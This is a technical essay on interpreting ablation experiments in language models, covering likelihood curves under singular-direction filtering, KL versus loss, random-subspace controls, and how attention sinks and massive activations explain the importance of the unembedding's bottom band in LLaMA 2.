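The same component can have a gradual curve in one basis and an abrupt one in another. When Cancedda filtered the layer-0 MLP's output with the unembedding's directions, the loss recovered steadily once he kept about 40% of them. With the embedding's directions, it stayed near 9 nats until he kept about 90%. The model, the texts and the MLP output were the same, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of basis.

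A sudden drop is more informative. For the layer-3 MLP, the loss stayed high until the bottom band was restored, so the model needs that band even when it has all the others, though the band might be useless alone. Restoring the last band also turns the filter off, so the same drop would appear if removing any 5% of the directions, not just the bottom ones, kept the loss high. Cancedda's comparison with random directions makes that explanation unlikely here, since even his double filter, which removes less than the nested one, always did more damage to this MLP than deleting random directions did.

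A flat stretch at a high loss means that the directions restored there don't help yet. The model may not use them, or it may need them together with others that are still missing. A flat stretch at the unmodified loss means that the model can do without the remaining directions on these texts, though this may be only because the removed components are small in norm. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), as activations were pushed further along fixed directions, the KL divergence typically stayed flat at first and then rose roughly linearly. The last few hundred directions of a nested curve might therefore look unimportant because removing them changes the activations too little to leave the flat range.

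Sometimes the loss dips below that of the unmodified model. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) reports such dips when the small singular values are removed from single weight matrices of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. This intervention changes weights rather than activations, but the two are equivalent for the matrix through which an MLP reads the stream. If Wₖ keeps the first k singular values of W, then Wₖx = WPₖx, so truncating W has the same effect as projecting x on its way into that one MLP. The largest gains came from truncating these input matrices in the later layers.

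They attribute this to the small components acting as noise. When they kept only those components, the matrix pushed the model towards common words such as "of", or towards a wrong answer of the right type. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because when the model got a question right after a mild reduction, it also got it right after stronger ones. But someone who tries every layer and every k and reports the lowest loss will find some dips by luck, and should check them on new texts. The rescaling at the next normalization can also cause a dip by making the model more confident, which by itself lowers the loss if the original model was underconfident on these texts.

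### Thresholds depend on the tolerance

It is tempting to summarize a curve by the number of directions at which it has recovered, and to say that the model needs that many. Whether this number means much depends on how steep the curve is. Suppose the loss above the unmodified level is roughly

excess(k) = 5 exp(−k/500) nats

in a stream with 4,096 dimensions. The k at which the excess falls to a tolerance ε is 500 ln(5/ε).

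| Tolerance (nats) | Directions "needed" |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 805 |
| 0.1 | 1,956 |
| 0.01 | 3,107 |

Making the tolerance ten times stricter raises the count by about 1,150, and the curve gives no basis for choosing one of these rows over another. If the loss instead falls by 3 nats at a single band, every tolerance from 0.1 to 2 nats gives the same count.

Cancedda's results have the same problem. With a tail-preserving filter after layer 12, removing 25% of the directions raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the right token from about 8.5% to 6.5%. He counts this loss as low, which it is compared with the loss under other filters. The rise of 0.27 nats still exceeds a tolerance of 0.1 nats, so some of the removed directions are necessary by that standard.

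Stating the threshold as a percentage still requires choosing the percentage. If the loss is 10.5 nats with nothing kept and 2.5 with everything kept, recovering 90% of the difference leaves it at 3.3, where the typical probability of the right token is less than half its original value. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments that replace activations, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) suggest weighing the size of the retained part against the performance it recovers. They consider recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. For a likelihood curve, this means publishing the whole curve, or at least the threshold at several tolerances.

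One could avoid choosing a tolerance by finding the smallest k at which the loss returns to its original value. The 1,886 directions for the passage about the meaning of life came from a binary search for this k. But binary search assumes that the curve crosses the target once, and a bumpy curve may cross it several times. Matching the original loss also doesn't mean that the original computation has been restored. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that some attention heads consistently make predictions worse, so a partial model that lacks these heads and half of the helpful ones can appear to have recovered completely. The same could happen with directions. If adding one missing direction would lower the loss by 0.3 nats and adding another would raise it by 0.3, the curve is already at its final level without either.

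### Credit depends on the order

A nested curve restores directions in a fixed order, and the drop in loss when each one returns can depend on which directions are already present. The drops therefore don't properly divide the model's performance among the directions, even though they always add up to the total drop. The two cases below show this with two directions, A and B. In the first, A and B are redundant, so the model does nearly as well with either as with both. In the second, they are complementary, and neither helps without the other.

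| | Redundant | Complementary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss with A and B | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Loss with only one of them | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| Loss with neither | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Credit if A returns first | A 2.9, B 0.1 | A 0, B 3.0 |
| Credit if B returns first | A 0.1, B 2.9 | A 3.0, B 0 |
| Rise when only one is removed | 0.1 | 3.0 |

In the redundant case, the direction added back first gets nearly all the credit. If directions are added back in order of singular value, the one with the larger value will look 29 times as important, although the two are interchangeable to the model. In the complementary case, the direction added back last gets all the credit.

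Removing one direction at a time doesn't depend on order, but it also misjudges both cases. Two redundant directions seem almost irrelevant because removing either one has an effect of 0.1, yet removing both has an effect of 3.0. Two complementary directions have effects of 3.0 each, which add up to 6.0, although removing both has an effect of only 3.0. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these patterns as OR and AND gates. Finding both parts requires damaging a working model for an AND gate and repairing a damaged model for an OR gate.

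The difference between the two kinds of experiment has an exact form. The effect of removing both directions is the sum of the single effects and an interaction:

effect(A and B) = effect(A) + effect(B) + I(A, B)

The interaction is +2.8 in the redundant case and −3.0 in the complementary one. With more directions, there are also interactions among three or more of them. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) work this out for attention heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and the algebra is the same for bands. Removing band k from the full model measures only its own effect. The drop in a nested curve when band k returns measures that effect plus band k's interactions with every combination of the later bands, which are all still missing. The two measurements are equal only for the last band, since nothing else is missing when it returns. The drop for band 1 includes its interactions with all nineteen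 other bands.

Gong and colleagues also show that these interactions can be large in a real model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small gives "Mary" a logit 2.57 higher than "John", and three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the right name. Removing all three changes the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three and their backups together does 1.9 times the total damage of removing each head separately.

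Removing heads one at a time cannot distinguish a backup that does nothing in the intact model from an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues therefore measured how much the effect of removing each head grew once the three main heads were gone. This growth ranked a randomly chosen known backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The analogous test for bands is to remove each band twice, once alone and once with a second band already missing. Twenty bands form 190 pairs, which is practical to test at one layer but takes a lot of compute across a whole model.

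Later layers can compensate for a removed direction, making it look less important even if no other direction in the same stream holds a copy of its information. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one layer's attention heads are removed, a later layer often makes up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this repair generally imperfect, though sometimes complete or even excessive, and warned that components near the borderline of importance may be misclassified.

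Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in a preprint, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, that later directions oppose a signal all along and ease off when it is removed, whereas the usual view is that a backup switches on after the damage. They had four models judge statements true or false and found one or two MLP neurons per model that carried more than half of the verdict. They then moved these neurons gradually from their value on a true statement to their value on the matching false one, or the reverse, and measured what other directions contributed. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons and eased off as the signal weakened. A likelihood curve can be read in much the same way under either account, because the rise in loss is the direction's contribution minus whatever later layers make up for.

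### Four scores for the same intervention

The vertical axis usually shows the loss on the actual next token, but an experimenter can also plot the KL divergence from the original prediction, the share of positions where the most probable token stays the same, or accuracy on a task. These measures can rank interventions in opposite ways. Suppose a model gives "cup" a probability of 0.6 and "glass" 0.4, and the text continues with "cup". An intervention that raises the probability of "cup" to 0.9 has a lower loss than one that leaves both probabilities unchanged, but a higher KL divergence.

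| New probabilities | Change in NLL | KL | Top token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cup 0.95, glass 0.05 | −0.46 | 0.56 | same |
| cup 0.48, glass 0.52 | +0.22 | 0.03 | different |

The first intervention produces a much larger KL divergence than the second, but it did no harm by the other measures. The second barely changed the probabilities, but it changed the top token, which would count as an error on a task.

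The link between NLL and KL follows from the softmax. If an intervention adds δₜ to the logit of each token t, the new log-probability is

log p′(t) = log p(t) + δₜ − log Σₛ p(s) exp(δₛ)

For the token y that actually comes next, the NLL therefore changes by

ΔNLL = log Σₛ p(s) exp(δₛ) − δ_y

Averaging the same expression over the model's own prediction, instead of evaluating it at y, gives the KL divergence. Writing δ̄ for the average logit change Σₛ p(s) δₛ, one gets

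KL(p‖p′) = log Σₛ p(s) exp(δₛ) − δ̄

and subtracting the two leaves

ΔNLL = KL(p‖p′) + (δ̄ − δ_y)

Xu gives an equivalent form of this relation. For small changes, the KL term is about half the probability-weighted variance of the δₜ, so it grows with the square of the change and can't be negative. The term in brackets grows in proportion to the change and can have either sign. For a small intervention, the bracketed term is larger in magnitude, so the loss falls on tokens whose logits rose more than average and increases on the others.

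Over many texts these gains and losses tend to cancel. If the actual tokens were random draws from the model's own predictions, the bracket would average to exactly zero, and the mean rise in NLL would equal the mean KL. If two candidate tokens each have probability 0.5, and an intervention raises one logit by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1, the NLL changes by about −0.1 or +0.1 depending on which token occurs, while the KL is 0.005 either way. It would take about 1,600 tokens to distinguish a mean NLL rise of 0.005 from zero at two standard errors, so KL is better for detecting small effects. The square also explains some of the flatness at the start of KL curves, even where the logits respond linearly.

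Real text isn't drawn from the model, so the bracket can have a nonzero average. The loss dips below the original when this average is negative and larger in magnitude than the KL. The modified model then differs from the original but fits the text better. The KL is a better measure for finding which directions reproduce the original model, because such a dip appears in it as a deviation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability (2023)* makes a similar point about the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer, where a partial model can exceed the full model's value as well as fall short of it.

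Averages can also hide how uneven an effect is. When Xu compared changes in the bottom band with random changes of the same length, the median difference in loss was close to zero, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the average difference.

Scores that count top tokens have the opposite weakness, because they change only when a different token takes first place. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such scores may give all the credit to the one contribution that happens to cross the threshold. When Xu removed the bottom 5% of the raw unembedding's directions in two Qwen3 models, the median rank of the original top token was 3,434 in the smaller model and 37,732 in the larger one, compared with 57 and 1,110 after random removals of equal length. Yet the token stayed first in 15 to 16% of documents, against 5 to 13% after the random removals, so a top-token score makes the random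 removals look more damaging.

Accuracy on a narrow task may improve while general prediction gets worse. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, reducing a single layer raised GPT-J's accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.3% to 24.1%. For the MLP input matrices, perplexity (the exponential of the NLL) on the model's training data rose from 4.8 to 5.0, an increase in NLL of about 0.04 nats.

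The choice of score doesn't always matter. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports that KL and a measure of similarity inside the model picked out nearly the same heads and neurons. But *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes a factual recall experiment in GPT-2 XL where a ratio measuring how strongly the effects favoured the subject's last token was 4.33 using probability and 1.22 using logit difference. Once the model has run, calculating several scores takes almost no extra compute, so there is little reason to report only one.

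### Random subspaces as a control

Deleting any 5% of the stream might do some damage. The standard control, which Cancedda used, is to delete the same number of randomly drawn perpendicular directions and compare the curves. If deleting the chosen band does no more damage than deleting random directions, the result gives no reason to think the band is special.

However, replacing the same number of directions rarely changes the state by the same amount. A random subspace with r of the stream's d dimensions contains, on average, the fraction r/d of any vector's squared length. Removing a random 5% of the dimensions therefore removes about 5% of the squared length, but a band from a singular value decomposition may contain far more or far less. In Llama-3.1-8B, Xu found that replacing the bottom band's component with its mean changes the final state 4.5 times as much, measured by squared length,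 as the same replacement in a random subspace of equal rank. The factor is between 2.8 and 5.6 in seven of the other nine models, and close to one (0.92 and 0.96) only in the two smallest Pythia models.

KL grows with the square of a small change, so removing 4.5 times as much squared length would produce about 4.5 times the KL even if the model were no more sensitive to the bottom band than to other directions. The mismatch can be worse in the middle layers. If the bottom band holds 99% of the squared length of the sink token's vector, deleting it removes about twenty times as much squared length as deleting a random 5% of directions.

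Xu's main comparison corrects for this by multiplying each random change by

√(squared length of the band's change / squared length of the random change)

separately for every document. With a factor of 4.5, the random change becomes about 2.1 times as long. This makes the lengths equal, but it also changes the kind of intervention. The unscaled change moves the component to its mean, and 2.1 times that change overshoots and leaves the component on the other side, at −1.1 times its original deviation. One could instead delete more random directions, about 920 of them in place of 205 in Llama-3.1-8B. That control would still be a removal, but it would no longer match the band's rank. Xu also reports the comparison without rescaling, and the bottom band changed the prediction more than the random subspaces in that version too, so the conclusion doesn't hang on the overshoot.

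Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along most. A uniformly random direction lies mostly along those where they hardly vary, so it differs from real variation even when the lengths match. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) uses a stricter control, drawing random points from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as 32,000 real activations. To stand out against this control, a band has to do more damage than ordinary variation between texts would.

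The strictest option is to match the damage. To check that the backup heads were specific to the three heads they had removed, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the real set in damage to the task, displacement of the output and depth. With these sets removed, their method ranked the known backups above other heads only about 40% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Matching the damage is the right control for claims about what kind of harm deleting a band does, such as that it affects long-range facts more than grammar, but it can't show how harmful the deletion is.

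### Writers and readers at different layers

A curve for one layer gives little evidence of where the information came from. Suppose the MLP in layer 3 writes a signal into some band, and components in layers 10 and 20 each use it to lower the loss by 1 nat. The table shows how much the loss rises when we delete the band from the whole stream after a layer, or only from that layer's MLP output.

| Layer | Band deleted from the stream | Band deleted from the MLP's write |
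| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

Filtering the stream after layer 9 does as much harm as filtering it after layer 3, although layer 9 neither writes nor reads the signal. A rise after layer L means that something at or before L put content into the band and something after L still uses it. The change from one layer to the next is more informative. The jump between layers 2 and 3 indicates which layer writes the signal, and the drops at layers 10 and 20 indicate which layers read it.

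Filtering what a component writes to the residual stream tests that component directly. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Cancedda found that even a mild filter on the stream after layer 3 raises the loss considerably, and so does filtering the output of that layer's MLP alone. But if the MLP in layer 5 wrote a second copy of the signal, deleting either MLP's copy alone would raise the loss only a little, and only the stream filter after layer 5 would remove both copies.

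Differences in height between layers are hard to interpret. The residual stream's norm and the share of it that lies in the band both change with depth, so the same filter can remove a tenth of the vector at one layer and half of it at another. Filtering at an early layer also leaves more later layers that can compensate for the damage or amplify it.

One can find which later components read the band by deleting it from the input to one component at a time, without changing the stream elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda call the general technique path patching. In the example, deleting the band from the input to the component in layer 10 would lower the log-likelihood by 1 nat. Deleting it from the input to a component in layer 12 would have no effect, although the signal is still in the stream when layer 12 runs.

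## Filtering LLaMA 2 layer by layer

Cancedda filtered both single MLP writes and the whole residual stream of LLaMA 2 to find out what the models use the unembedding's bottom band for. He calls the span of this band the dark subspace, after dark matter, which interacts with light only indirectly. He studied the pretrained models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, not the chat versions. Most of the detailed results are for the 13-billion-parameter model, whose 40 layers he numbers from 0 to 39.

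His sample is small, with 405 English web texts that average only 33 tokens. He explains that he had too many filters and layers to test to use more text. These short texts were enough to show that the dark subspace has a use, but they are a weak test of his original idea that it holds long-range facts.

### The MLP in layer 3

Some attention heads and MLPs have output matrices that map mainly into the dark subspace, where the unembedding hardly responds. These components may be useless for prediction, and training may have directed their output there because it does the least harm. If so, deleting that output should leave the loss unchanged.

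The output matrix of the layer 0 MLP has large projections on the dark subspace, but the double filter did about as much damage as deleting random directions, so the model's predictions don't seem to depend much on what this MLP writes there. In layer 3, however, the predictions depend on the bottom band of the MLP's output.

Filtering the whole stream indicated the same layer. The double filter still did more damage than random deletion when Cancedda applied it after later layers, up to somewhere between layers 20 and 25.

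These filters act on every token at once, so they can't show which tokens matter. Cancedda therefore plotted the length of Token 0's stream vector from layer to layer. After a few layers of little change, the layer-3 MLP adds a very long vector that lies almost completely in the dark subspace. This vector stays in the stream until the last few layers, where MLPs and attention heads cancel it and then replace it with a vector that encodes the model's prediction of how a text begins.

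He identified this long vector as what makes Token 0 an attention sink. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend to something. Xiao and colleagues, who described attention sinks in 2023, had found that models reading a long stream of text fail abruptly once the first tokens leave the attention window.

To see what happens without a sink, suppose a head gives Token 0 a score of 5 and three other tokens a score of 0 each. After the softmax, Token 0 gets 98% of the attention and the other three share 2%. If a filter deletes what distinguishes Token 0, its score also falls to 0 and each token gets 25%. The head then copies from the three ordinary tokens with almost 40 times the weight it gave them before. If many heads do this in many layers, they add a large amount of content to the stream that the sink would normally have kept out.

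Cancedda adds that what heads copy from the sink should disturb the next-token prediction as little as possible. This may be part of the reason for using the dark subspace, but storing a vector there doesn't guarantee that copying it will have little effect on the prediction. A head's value and output matrices transform the vector before it reaches another token's stream, and they could turn a dark vector into one that changes the logits.

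### Swapping between texts and filtering Token 0 alone

The evidence so far is circumstantial. The layer-3 MLP writes a long dark vector into Token 0, and the loss depends on dark directions after layer 3. But the other tokens also have dark components, and the loss might depend on those. Two further experiments on the 13-billion-parameter model distinguish these possibilities. In the first, Cancedda exchanged the filtered components between texts, which leaves Token 0 unchanged. In the second, he deleted the components from Token 0 only.

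| Intervention on the stream | Token 0 | Other tokens | Sudden drop in loss when the bottom band returns? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete from all tokens | deleted | deleted | yes |
| Swap with another text | unchanged | replaced | no |
| Delete from Token 0 only | deleted | unchanged | yes |

The last row is the strongest evidence in the paper. The other tokens' streams don't change at the filtered layer, so any rise in loss must come from what later heads do with the altered Token 0. Token 0's vector is identical in all 405 texts, so it carries no information about which text the model is reading, yet deleting part of it produces the most striking feature of the curves. The model uses this vector as a fixed component, much as it uses a weight, and a likelihood curve alone can't distinguish that role from carrying information about the text.

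The swap is less decisive about the other tokens. The missing drop means only that exchanging their bottom-band components adds no sudden damage to what swapping the other bands has already done, so the exchange may still do harm. Each donor component also comes from the same position and layer in another text. If the band held information about a token's position, the swap would put back almost the same content and the loss would barely change. A fourth experiment, deleting the band from every token except Token 0, would remove shared and positional content too, but it would bring back the problem that zero may be an unusual value.

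Cancedda concludes that the main function of the dark subspace is to make the attention sink possible. The evidence supports this well as a claim about what matters most for the loss on short texts in this model. The subspace may also have smaller uses that an average over 13,268 tokens would not reveal.

### Keeping the sink and deleting other bands

If the bottom band matters mostly because of the sink, deleting its neighbours while keeping it should raise the loss only slightly. When Cancedda used the tail-preserving filter, which keeps the bottom band, to delete a quarter of the directions (bands 15 to 19) after layer 12, the loss rose by only 0.27 nats. These five bands have larger singular values than the bottom band, so they affect the logits more directly, yet deleting them at this layer raises the loss much less than removing the sink does.

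He repeated the experiment on 117 pieces of code (14,641 tokens) from solutions to programming contests, and on the other two LLaMA 2 models, and considers the result confirmed. The code sample makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to English prose, but texts in other scripts remain untested. The maps for the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models have no value for some combinations of filter and layer because the loss diverged on at least one text.

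Cancedda suggests using this result to compress models. One could rotate the residual stream so that its coordinates coincide with the unembedding's singular directions, then drop the coordinates that have small singular values but aren't involved in the sink. However, he applies the filter after only one layer at a time, whereas a compressed model would lack those directions at every layer. The small rise in loss from filtering after layer 12 therefore can't be used to estimate how much compression would raise the loss, because small increases at 40 layers could easily add up to a large one.

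### Text generated under the filters

Cancedda also had the filtered 13-billion-parameter model continue some prompts. The double filter often made it repeat itself. With 5% of the spectrum filtered after layer 1, the model continued a news item about a baby tuatara, a New Zealand reptile, by repeating "a tuatara that is a tuatara". With 10% filtered after layer 3, it continued a prompt about watching grizzly bears with a string of isolated letters and numbers. With the tail-preserving filter, the text stayed coherent whichever layer was filtered, even with 10 to 20% of the directions removed. A typical continuation gave plausible weights for male and female bears.

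Repetition would be expected if heads that normally attend to the sink began copying from ordinary tokens instead, which Cancedda suggests as a possibility. The samples also show that filtering does less damage in later layers. With 5% filtered after layer 32 or 38, the double filter left the text fluent. The sink vector is still in the stream for most of these later layers, so the damage is probably smaller because few layers remain in which a missing sink could do harm.

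The samples from the earliest layers are harder to explain. The sink vector doesn't exist before the MLP in layer 3 writes it, so a filter after layer 1 can't delete it. The filter may instead delete something the MLP needs to produce the vector. In that case, the dark subspace would carry both the sink and its trigger. Filtering Token 0 alone after layer 1 would then do as much harm as filtering all tokens there.

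With 20% of the directions missing after layer 3, random deletion produced nonsense and the tail-preserving filter produced readable prose. This doesn't show that the neighbouring bands are less useful than random directions, because random deletion also removes about a fifth of the sink vector's squared length. A fair control would delete random directions from outside the bottom band. Each text is also a single random sample, so the texts illustrate the result more than they test it.

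### The smaller and the larger model

The other two models have the same kind of component in different layers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the MLP in layer 1 creates the sink vector, and its loss curves resemble those of layer 3 in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the MLPs in layers 2 and 8 build the vector in two steps.

The sink vector lies in the bottom band of the unembedding in all three models, but in the bottom band of the embedding only in the two smaller ones. A filter based on the embedding's smallest singular directions would therefore capture the sink in the 13-billion-parameter model and miss it in the 70-billion-parameter one, even though the models come from one family and share a tokenizer. The double filter should also miss most of the sink in the 70-billion-parameter model, because it starts by projecting onto the embedding's tail.

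### Other tokens that attract attention

A few tokens besides Token 0 receive attention from many later tokens. They appear as bright columns in a plot of the attention weights, so Cancedda calls them attention bars. He suspected they were additional sinks with stream vectors similar to Token 0's.

To test this, he took every combination of a token and a layer, leaving out layers 0 to 3, Token 0 and the last four tokens of each text. He selected the combinations where the token received, on average, more than 0.018 of the later tokens' attention, with a variance below 0.01. Of the 404,748 combinations, 12,236 met these thresholds, which he set by hand. The bar for "heavily attended" is low, since in a text of 33 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would give each token at least 0.03.

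For each selected combination, Cancedda divided the length of the vector's part in the dark subspace by the length of the rest. From about layer 13 on, this ratio grew considerably for the heavily attended tokens, while the average over all tokens stayed below 0.75. Heavily attended tokens therefore tend to have large dark components, but their cosine similarity with Token 0's vector was close to zero, about the same as for other tokens. They seem to occupy a different part of the dark subspace. Cancedda says the result neither confirms nor refutes the idea that they are extra sinks, and he proposes splitting the bottom band more finely to find out.

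The large number of combinations makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because they come from 11,243 tokens counted once for each of 36 layers, and a token's vector is similar from one layer to the next. The layer at which these tokens' dark components become large is more informative. If the layer-3 MLP turned these tokens into sinks the way it does Token 0, the components should be large from layer 4 on, not only from layer 13.

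Later work suggests that secondary sinks may depend more on the text than Token 0 does. *Attention Sinks*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, distinguishes the first token, which is a sink in every prompt, from punctuation marks, which become sinks only in some prompts. It proposes that sinks catch a sequence of tokens and tag them with a common direction. Such a tag could carry information about the text, so a dark component may do more than absorb surplus attention.

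### How the sink vector arises

The long vector in Token 0 is an example of what other researchers call massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of a few tokens' stream vectors. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them in several Llama and Qwen models in a preprint, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. In LLaMA 2, they found the same MLPs as Cancedda, in layer 1 of the 7-billion-parameter model and layer 3 of the 13-billion-parameter one. They also found the components that cancel the vector at the end, which in the 13-billion-parameter model are the MLP in layer 38 and the attention component in layer 39. Their results are good independent support for his account because they followed individual coordinates and didn't use singular directions.

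They also explain how one MLP can produce such a long vector. A Llama MLP computes two linear functions of its input, passes one of them through a smooth nonlinearity, and multiplies the results. For the tokens in question the nonlinearity changes almost nothing, and in the neurons that matter both functions respond to nearly the same direction s. The product is then close to a square, so for a normalized input h, the output in an extreme coordinate k is about

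λₖ (s · h)²

with a large factor λₖ. A token whose component along s is 20 times as large as another's gets an output 400 times as large. Since all the extreme coordinates share one direction s, they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

The first token reaches this direction because its position lets it attend only to itself. Each early attention component therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and these maps turn its vector towards s. Sun and colleagues put each of LLaMA 2's 32,000 vocabulary items in first place, and 31,889 of them developed massive activations in the 13-billion-parameter model, so the special beginning-of-sequence token is not essential. This mechanism might also explain the repetitive text under the early filters. If s has a large component in the dark subspace, deleting that subspace after layer 1 would prevent the layer-3 MLP from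 producing its large output. It would be easy to test this, without running any text through the model, by measuring how much of s lies in the bottom band.

The next normalization makes the vector useful to attention heads. A few coordinates account for nearly all of the vector's length, so dividing by the root mean square shrinks the other coordinates almost to zero and leaves a vector that is nearly the same in every prompt. A head sets its attention by comparing vectors called keys with the current token, and the keys computed from this vector usually vary in only one or two dimensions. A head can easily learn to give a high score to a key that varies so little.

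Periods and newlines can go through the same process if they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, Sun and colleagues found that the vectors of all tokens with massive activations become almost parallel after the MLP has acted. Cancedda's attention bars, however, have near-zero similarity to Token 0. The results may differ because Cancedda selected tokens by the attention they receive, while Sun and colleagues selected them by the size of their activations. Cancedda's sample may therefore consist mostly of tokens that attract attention in some other way.

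The same life cycle appears in Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, with a sharp rise in one or two early components and a sharp fall near the end. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), another preprint, also reports that massive activations appear abruptly within one layer. In models with ordinary softmax attention and normalization before each component, Token 0 should therefore carry a long, constant vector through the middle layers, and any filter that deletes this vector should raise the loss steeply.

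Whether the vector lies in the unembedding's bottom band is less certain. Sun and colleagues measured coordinates but didn't compare them with the unembedding. For LLaMA 2, the two findings can be combined. If a few coordinates make up nearly the whole vector, and the vector is almost completely dark, then the unembedding must barely respond to that combination of coordinates. Another model could use coordinates that its unembedding does respond to, because its last layers cancel the vector anyway. Measuring the share of Token 0's squared length in the bottom band at each layer would settle this for any open model in a single run.

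The bottom band may also have different uses in other models. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, applied an analysis like Cancedda's to Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models. They found that the directions with the largest and the smallest singular values most strongly influence the scores of very common tokens. Their analysis concerns the output step, which comes after the attention sink has had its effect.

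### Models that need no sink

Cancedda warned that other models might form sinks differently or not need them, and some recent models do have an alternative to sinks. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Wang and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, multiplied the output of each attention head by gate values between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token's stream vector. When a head has nothing useful to add, its gate values can be near 0, so its surplus attention does no harm wherever it goes. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* reports that Qwen3-Next uses such gates.

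In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gates reduced the average share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. They also reduced the largest activation, averaged over layers, from 1,053 to 94, and perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and got similar results. Their sink ratio measures how common sinks are among the heads, so the percentages in the table are comparable only within each study.

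| Study | Variant | Sink measure | Peak activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qiu and colleagues | No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| | Gates on head outputs | 4.8% | 94 |
| | Gates on the values only | 29.7% | 125 |
| Sun and colleagues | Standard model | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| | Extra normalization of each output | 44.7% | 520 |
| | Gates on head outputs | 4.5% | 202 |
| | Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

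Sinks and massive activations usually occur together, but either can exist without much of the other. Extra normalization makes the activations much smaller but leaves the sinks in place. The model in the last row has weaker sinks than the standard model, but its activations are ten times as large. It was trained only on predictions with at least about a thousand tokens of context, which seems to remove most of the need for sinks. Sun and colleagues interpret sinks as a way for heads to ignore distant text when nearby words are enough.

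Likelihood curves should differ between these cases. A gated model has little sink to destroy, so the sudden drop at the bottom band should mostly disappear if the sink caused it. If the drop persisted, the bottom band would have to matter for another reason, so a gated model is a good place to look for the long-range facts Cancedda originally had in mind. In a model with extra normalization, Token 0 is still a sink, but no single long vector dominates its stream, and the features that mark it could lie in any band. Filtering only Token 0 would still show how much the model depends on it.

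The gate's design matters, though. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, gate values shared by all heads lowered the first token's share only to 30.1%, and gates that don't depend on the input lowered it only to 36.4%. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, failed to reproduce the effect in models with about one million parameters. They caution that such small models don't predict results at full scale, so their finding is weak evidence against the two larger studies.

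Another remedy changes the softmax itself. If a head gives the tokens scores s₁, s₂ and so on, its weights become

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (c + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

Ordinary attention has c = 0, and a variant called off-by-one softmax has c = 1. A model can also learn c separately for each head. In the earlier example, a head with c = exp(5) and three tokens scored at 0 gives them 2% of its attention in total, just as it would with a sink, but the other 98% goes to no token. Such a head doesn't need Token 0 to be marked with a long vector, so by the same reasoning as for gates, the drop at the bottom band should shrink or vanish. The gating experiments are only indirect evidence for this, because a gate adapts to the current token while a learned c stays fixed for each head.

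Some new designs change the residual stream as well as attention. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Moonshot's Kimi K3 has gated attention in only 24 of its 93 layers, and the other 69 use linear attention with a fixed-size running memory. Kimi K3 also replaces the plain sum of writes with a weighted combination of earlier layers' outputs, using learned weights that can differ from layer to layer. No single vector after layer 12 then holds everything later layers will receive, so an experimenter would have to filter each stored output or each layer's weighted combination separately.

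## Subspaces fitted to single texts in Llama 3

Working with Llama-3-8B, tailcalled computed a new set of directions for each text, whereas Cancedda had used the same set for every text. The aim was to find the part of the residual stream that the model uses for a given topic. The idea came from activation engineering, in which researchers steer a model by adding vectors to its residual stream. If such vectors have meanings, the model should use different directions for a passage about relativity than for a list of French colour words, apart from some shared directions for general skills such as grammar.

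tailcalled used four texts, each a short prompt followed by the model's own continuation. For each text, tailcalled stacked the writes from all layers, decomposed the stack into singular directions, projected every write onto the first n of them, and searched for the n at which the loss on that text returned to its original level.

| Text | n | Share of the 4,096 dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The meaning of life | 1,886 | 46% |
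| The theory of relativity | 3,329 | 81% |
| Congratulations on a launch | 2,696 | 66% |
| English–French word list | 2,518 | 61% |

### Runaway writes

The author's working notes describe how the probability of a passage on the meaning of life changed with the number of directions kept. The probability was low and erratic with fewer than about 300 directions, steadier but still low from 300 to 1,500, and rose to normal between 1,500 and 2,000. The author also measured the length of the writes before and after the projection. With few directions kept, the writes were short, so the layers had little effect. In the middle range they became very large, and they shrank again just as the probability recovered. The author thought that the network has runaway dynamics that something normally suppresses, and that the projection breaks this suppression.

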